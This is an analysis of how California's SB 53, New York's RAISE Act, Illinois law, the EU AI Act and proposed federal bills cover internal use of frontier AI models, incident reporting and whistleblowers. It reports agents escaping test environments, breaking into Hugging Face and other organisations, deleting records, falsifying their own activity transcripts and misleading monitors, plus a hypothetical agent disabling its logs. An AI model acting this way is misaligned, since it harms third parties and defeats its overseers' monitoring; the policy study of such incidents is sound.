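On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Sabotage is especially relevant to internal use because a model working on the company's own code has the most opportunity for it. Anthropic is keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

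OpenAI similarly uses two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is its framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond the law.

The newer document's risk assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to models in internal use only "in some cases", and then only to risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That seems narrower than SB 53, which requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general and mentions oversight only as one example. For example, an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a biological attack would create a risk from internal use even if the model never circumvented oversight.

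In its defence, OpenAI could point to other passages in the framework, which say that it covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models and that a model may be approved for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that someone decides on internal use, but the framework sets no number of users or level of access that triggers the decision. Its examples of when OpenAI may run lighter evaluations are the release of an updated model and a possible material change in a model's risk, and they don't include an internal rollout.

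The framework gives no schedule for sending summaries to OES, and SB 53 does not require a public one, since a company has to communicate its schedule only to OES. Cal OES's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the requirement to submit the summaries and links to a secure portal for them. It does not report how many have arrived, from which companies or on what schedules, so the public cannot tell from it whether developers are complying.

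Vague wording also limits what the state can enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. Every company assessed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the companies' safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". The assessment predates SB 53 taking effect, so it did not evaluate the frameworks now in force. But the law gives companies a reason to stay vague, because precise commitments are easier to break.

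### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The release was public, but the safeguards in question are for large-scale internal deployment, where they are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes the model as the first the company launched while treating it as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works towards goals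 its developers did not intend.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report it released with the model.

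The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, did not find the wording ambiguous.

SB 53's good-faith exception may not protect OpenAI, because it covers statements, not failures to comply with a framework. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, as the accusation assumes, an honest misreading of it could still be a violation, though perhaps a less severe one. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI should have published the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. If the clarification only explained the existing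 meaning, a court would still have to decide whether the explanation was right.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation therefore shows how someone might use SB 53 to challenge a company's internal safeguards, but not whether the state agrees with it.

The dispute returned after the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that a model that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy. Other experts thought the model had reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed,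 but noted that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the breach may not have shown. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was reviewing the incident.

By then, OpenAI's framework for SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework. Its top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the "critical" level but includes no matching promise to halt development. The promise to halt is in the document that Nolan calls voluntary, so breaking it might not count as breaking the framework that California enforces. The rule against misleading statements would still apply to what OpenAI says about that promise. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also concluded that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports.

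### Verification and proposed changes

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence for it, while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. The report presents the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that early choices about which companies the law covers and how detailed frameworks must be will shape the state's approach for years. One author now works at OES and another at Anthropic.

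California has limited means of verifying what developers report about internal use. SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, question the staff who wrote it or test the model. A company could comply with subdivision (d) by sending four accurate but uninformative summaries a year. OES could ask for more, but it is unclear whether the company would have to answer.

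On 18 November the state proposed to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards set by the state and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends transparency about automated AI research, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. If lawmakers adopted the plan, independent testing of the example model would begin during training, before the first 50 researchers got their snapshot on 1 March.

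## New York, Illinois and proposed federal rules

New York and Illinois modelled their frontier AI laws on California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act gives the state more control over how developers report on internal use, but it covers only models with a connection to New York. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. No federal law specific to frontier AI requires a company to disclose an unreleased model, though two bills in Congress would.

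### Internal-use summaries in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She did so on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, replaces the entire original article and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

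The RAISE Act's definitions of "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" match SB 53's, so a company does not deploy a model by giving it to its own staff. The two laws require frameworks on the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes those frameworks as identical, but New York's wording is a little stricter. A California framework must describe how the developer approaches each topic, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that wrote only a sentence or two about risks from internal use would be in a weaker position in New York.

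Like California, New York requires large frontier developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state, but in New York it must request one, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) must agree. If the example company asked to report once a year, the office could refuse, and the three-month default would stand.

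The New York office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's sharing provision, by contrast, does not mention the summaries. From 2028, the New York office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. That report could include general patterns from the summaries.

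The office's power to make rules may matter most. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, a general power that SB 53 does not give to California's Office of Emergency Services. It could, for example, define when a company uses a model "extensively", or require a notice when staff first get access, which would reveal periods of internal use that fall between two quarterly summaries. But the act doesn't require the office to review the summaries or expressly allow it to demand the full assessments behind them.

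The summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, but the exemption covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A newspaper could argue that the summaries are therefore unprotected. It would probably lose, because section 1421 requires no separate report on internal use, so on that reading the exemption would cover nothing.

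### Models with a connection to New York

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if its development, deployment or operation takes place "in whole or in part" in New York State. A widely released model will nearly always meet this condition because some of its customers will be in New York, but a model used only in-house may not.

If the example company trains and uses its new model only in San Francisco and Dublin, the RAISE Act does not cover that model, even if the company sells older models to New Yorkers. The limit applies to each model separately. The company would have to give New York summaries about its use of the older models but not about the new model, which is probably more dangerous.

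However, the words "in part" make the condition easy to meet. If three researchers help train the model from an office in Manhattan, the company develops it partly in New York. If the model runs on servers in Buffalo, it operates there. A model that runs in Oregon while one engineer uses it from her flat in Brooklyn is harder to classify, because the act does not define "operating". If the model is a coding agent that edits files on her laptop, it arguably operates partly in New York. The argument is weaker if she only reads its answers in a browser. A company could avoid the question by blocking access from New York, but then its staff there could not use its best model.

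### Registration with the DFS office

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. Because the rule covers development, a company may have to register before it releases anything. California has no such requirement.

The statement identifies the company, its headquarters and New York offices, its main owners, and three people the office can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who has held a stake of at least 5 percent in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

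The list will show which companies have registered, but not which models they run, how many of those models are unreleased or what staff do with them. It could still reveal that a company with no public model is developing or running a frontier model in New York. If an investment bank trained one for its own traders and never released it, for example, outsiders might not otherwise know that the bank had such a model.

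The office could arguably also demand a list of models, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

### Illinois and its audits

SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also describes the three laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audits. Illinois therefore probably treats internal use much as the other two states do, not counting it as deployment but still requiring large developers to manage its risks. The details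 may still differ, since New York's law is also very similar to California's, yet the two differ on who approves a reporting schedule and who may see the summaries.

The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, although some law firms' headlines describe these as audits of AI models, which suggests that auditors will test the models themselves.

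The audit is annual and does not depend on a launch, so it could cover models that the company never releases. Suppose the example company promises in its framework to review its safeguards before giving a model to all staff. An auditor could check whether it did so before 1 April, even if no outsider ever used the model. However, the check would come afterwards, and the auditor would have little to examine if the company had promised only to "consider" a review. The audits also do not start until 2028.

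Illinois's public reports are less likely to cover models before release. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law requires transparency reports for new frontier models. If Illinois follows the timing in California and New York, a developer must publish the report when it deploys the model to a third party, and does not have to publish one for a model it keeps in-house.

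### The Risk Evaluation Act's ban on deployment

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply materials on request, and could not deploy a system until they did.

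This ban would not cover internal use, because to "deploy" a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused to cooperate could keep using its model in-house for years without breaking the ban.

Under the federal bill, a company that used a model only internally would still have a duty to cooperate with the Department of Energy. The duty would apply from the start of training, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The department could request the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of how the company trained it. The minimum fine for refusing would be $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year.

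The duty has two weaknesses for in-house models. The bill does not require a company to announce a new model, so officials might not know what to request. They could, however, ask each developer about every system above the threshold. The bill also covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company could argue that an internal tool does not qualify, but that would be hard to argue if its staff in San Francisco and Dublin used the tool to build products for sale.

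The word "custody" is also ambiguous after release. When a customer uses a model through a programming interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer could claim that the system never left its custody. The better reading is that the customer is outside the developer's custody and has access, because otherwise the ban would not cover most commercial launches. Unlike the state laws, the bill has no exception for outside evaluators, so giving them access before launch could count as deployment.

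*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the bill partly because it would help the government keep track of a fast-changing field. For in-house models, the government would have to get that knowledge by requesting materials.

The bill is not law. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it there in mid-2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

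### What the federal government can ask for now

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 adds a second voluntary arrangement for models, covering those with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

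If the example company took part, the government could examine its model from 1 June, a month before the forty partners got access. By then all staff would have been using the agent for two months, and the agent would have been working on its successor for one. Because the 30 days are counted back from a release, the arrangement also gives no starting date for a model that the company plans to keep in-house.

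No federal action so far has displaced the three state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The executive branch can still challenge them in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That case does not concern frontier models, but the government could use the same approach against a law that does.

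### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would both regulate internal use and displace state rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House bill in July with support from both parties. It adopts SB 53's definition of "deploy", so internal use is not deployment, but several of its duties apply to internal use directly:

- Large developers would send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them.
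- Very large developers would hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether they manage risks from internal use adequately.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

The proposed federal size thresholds also suit in-house models better than the states' do. A company would count as "large" if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The proposal could therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales, whereas the state laws would exempt it from internal-use summaries until its yearly revenue passed $500 million. To count as "very large", a developer would need $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same three years.

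Unless it provided otherwise, an emergency order would also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs. It would therefore cover a successor if the example company's agent had generated much of the successor's training data. But if the agent had only written the training code, the company could argue that the successor was not trained on the agent's outputs, and the Secretary might have to name the successor separately.

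The bill's rule against false statements is narrower than those in California and New York. It covers only the public reports that developers publish at deployment, while the state rules probably also cover internal-use summaries. The general federal law against lying to government agencies would fill part of this gap.

Section 9 would probably end the state summaries. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning frontier risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban on enforcing such laws and the sponsors' aim of uniform standards suggest that existing state duties would not survive, although the word "new" could mean that they would. A state would have a weak argument that the section does not cover internal use. One disclosure clause omits it, listing only risks from "development, training, evaluation,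 or release", but another covers the results of any evaluation for catastrophic risk, and the bill defines developers to include companies that build models "for internal use".

### The example model under each rule

The table uses hypothetical dates in 2028, when all the New York and Illinois duties are in force. It shows each bill as if it were law and its programme were running, but leaves out the FRONTIER Act's effect on the states. The company has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years, so it is large but not very large under the FRONTIER Act.

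| Rule | 1 April: all staff get the agent | 1 July: forty partners get access | No release at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Not deployed. Summaries due only if the company develops or operates the model partly in New York | Deployed. Public report due if the model has a New York connection, such as a partner there | Summaries continue on the same condition |
| Illinois | Probably not deployed. The yearly audit may cover the rollout | Probably deployed, with a public report | Audits may still cover it |
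| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Not deployed. Materials due on request | Deployed. Unlawful if the company has not cooperated | The ban never applies, but requests can continue |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not deployed. Summaries due, and emergency orders possible | Deployed. Public report due | Summaries and possible orders continue |

### One federal rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single federal rule want to spare developers from having to follow different laws in different states, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. For frontier developers, the state laws do not yet differ much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". A company could send much the same quarterly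 summary to California and New York.

There are better arguments for a federal rule on internal use. It would cover a model wherever in the country staff used it, so a company could not avoid reporting by keeping the model out of New York. The federal government also has technical expertise at CAISI and access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. And neither California's nor New York's law lets officials halt internal use in an emergency.

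The main argument for state rules is that they already exist. States can also improve on one another's laws, as Illinois did by adding audits. The result may be a "state-driven national standard" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Federal preemption would stop most of this experimentation. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The FRONTIER Act sets no time limit on preemption.

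The FRONTIER Act could also end state summaries of internal use months before federal ones began. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for the federal summaries, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress kept the state laws in force until the federal duties started, the bill would on balance improve oversight of internal use, because its powers go well beyond the states'. A federal law that displaced the state summaries without replacing them would make unreleased models less visible than they are now.

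Like the Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The next Congress may be more willing to act. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they won't end the patchwork of state laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any such law could also face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

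## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Most reports on in-house models are due on a set schedule or only after release. Incident reporting depends on what a model does, so a developer may have to report an incident involving an unreleased model as early as its first day of testing. Few events qualify, because most of the legal definitions require serious harm. Employees can also report a danger before it causes an incident, but the laws protect some employees better than others.

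### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, not only large ones, to report critical safety incidents to OES. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- Compromised weights: someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage.
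- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

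Deception is the only incident that is reportable even if it causes no harm. New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

None of the definitions mentions release, so incidents involving a model in testing count on the same terms as those involving a product. But the threshold for reporting is high. If a thief copied the example model's weights in April, while only staff could use it, the company would have to report the theft only if someone were hurt. If the agent copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a week, that would be reportable only if it injured someone or met the test for deception.

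Section 22757.13, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". Only the last item distinguishes in-house models from released ones.

The field is less informative than it looks, because a company that counts testing as development rather than use could answer "no" for a model that escaped from a test. Tests run by outside organisations are even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. "No" would be a natural answer there, because the institute, not Anthropic, was using the model.

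Members of the public, including companies that a model has attacked, can also report incidents. But a victim may not know enough to fill in the form, and OES is required to review only the reports from developers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July intrusion began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents that broke out ran on two models and were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

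One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The other was an internal research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI's technical report describes it as mainly responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", but a week later clarified that it had never intended to release the model. The difference matters in Europe because it is easier to argue that the AI Act covers a model on its way to the market than one that will stay in-house.

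The two companies' accounts give this order of events:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in the test environment begin reaching the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has also reported to law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
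| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI links that activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but that the company didn't know which model the agent ran on. The public therefore knew about the incident for five days before learning that it involved an unreleased model. Even a complete report from Hugging Face to OES on 16 July could not have answered the question about internal use.

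OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Nobody was hurt in any of these events, so SB 53 would have required a report only if one of them met the law's standard for deception.

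### Whether the intrusion was reportable in California

The intrusion caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, which leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena divide that definition into three elements and find each of them uncertain:

- Deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
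- Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.
- Materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest to satisfy, since an intrusion with limited financial harm is a long way from mass injury.

The case for finding deception has since become stronger. In October Bastians and Herbosch wrote that some agents had falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which looks much more like subverting a developer's monitoring. The element of catastrophic risk is still doubtful. A regulator could argue that a model able to break into a company's production systems without human direction has shown the kind of ability that makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely. But according to Pho, the state concluded that the breach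 did not meet the threshold, so in the state's view OpenAI had no duty to report it.

Whether SB 53 covers an incident also depends on compute, because the incident must involve a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models below that threshold, the law only encourages reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that public data does not show whether the internal model passed the threshold. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether it did.

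In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover losses of control like this one. The institute proposes requiring developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, including a model evading its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and the theft of unreleased weights. It also wants developers to report near misses. A list of observable events would be easier to apply than the current test for deception, which requires a company to judge, before it has finished investigating, how much an incident changes the risk of catastrophe.

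California requires little more than a date and a paragraph in each report, so the argument for a high threshold is weak here. That argument is that a low threshold could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports and distract a company's engineers during an emergency. It would be a good reason to limit long reports with short deadlines.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

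- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. Bastians and Herbosch think that harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, the intrusion was not an incident that OpenAI had to report.

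The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. Both give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document is binding, though the Commission follows its guidelines in enforcement.

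The model must also fall within the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol had been public for two days when its agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI had a reason to report regardless of the internal model's status. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the report then had to cover the internal model too, because an account that left out the main attacker would lack the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have depended on whether in-house use can place a model on the market, which is unsettled.

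### Deadlines

OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July. The table shows when a report would have been due under each set of rules, if the incident qualified and the rules were in force.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | 25 July |
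| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 4 August |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then disclose it to an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than OES. The Code's deadline depends on the type of harm and ranges from 2 days for harm to critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, with 10 days for a death.

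The Code also requires much more information than California does. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the model involved, the likely root cause and its own response. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, follow-up reports are optional, and the Institute for Law & AI finds nothing in SB 53 that lets OES demand one.

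New York's 72-hour deadline is short enough to require automated detection, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. But a deadline that runs from discovery does not penalise a company for discovering an incident late. OpenAI took nine days to connect its models to the intrusion, and could have taken nine weeks without missing California's deadline. The institute therefore recommends a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also set a 72-hour deadline, and three of the four kinds of incident it covers would be reportable even if they caused no harm.

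### What OpenAI reported to the EU

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Bastians and Herbosch say that OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, but they give no date, so the report may have come before or after the post. The Commission responded by opening talks with the company. It later found OpenAI's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

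OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has been uneven. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") cites a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed that the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission did receive a report about another incident in May, in which thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

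This record shows that OpenAI largely decides for itself what to tell the AI Office directly. It does not prove that the company broke the law, because the Act is unclear about how serious a breach must be. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to update the Act to cover models that are still in testing.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 24 July identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It began notifying those organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The report does not mention telling a regulator. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

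All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out to reach the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers all four. No regulator has publicly ruled on any of them, so the legal answers in the table are inferences from the definitions.

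| Model | What it did | SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Probably not reportable | Probably a serious breach, if the model was on the EU market |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Probably not reportable | As above, and possibly a breach of data protection rights |
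| Internal research model | Broke into third-party systems, then stopped when it realised they were real | Probably not reportable | Unclear, because no released model took part |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Probably not reportable | Arguably reportable once Anthropic found it |

The answers for California are alike because Anthropic describes no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. Mythos 5 is the closest case because it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real, and Anthropic found that this reasoning would have misled one of its newer monitors. A regulator might call this a deceptive technique if the model did not believe its own account. But Anthropic has only weak evidence about whether the model believed it, and reasoning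 badly in order to finish a task is not necessarily deception.

Anthropic had not yet released Opus 4.6 in January, so it arguably had no duty then to report the incident involving an early version. By August, when it found the incident, the finished model was on sale, and the Commission treats a model as the same one throughout its development. The better view is that a duty to report can arise on discovery, since the information would be as useful to the AI Office then as in January.

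The internal research model is the clearest example of the gap. It was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 and got into other organisations' systems, but the incident involved no released model that could bring it within the Act. Bastians and Herbosch suggest requiring reports on purely internal models whenever the effects in the EU are substantial, though they doubt the current text supports this.

### Whistleblowers in California

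An employee can report a danger that has not yet caused an incident. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent them from disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

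Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

Suppose a member of the example company's risk team discovers that the company went ahead with the April rollout without the safety review its framework promised. She can tell the Attorney General, even though no outsider uses the model and nothing has gone wrong. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices the agent disabling its own logs is probably not a covered employee, because managing that risk isn't his job. Contractors are not covered either.

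The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law protects "whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks" but did not mention this limit. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

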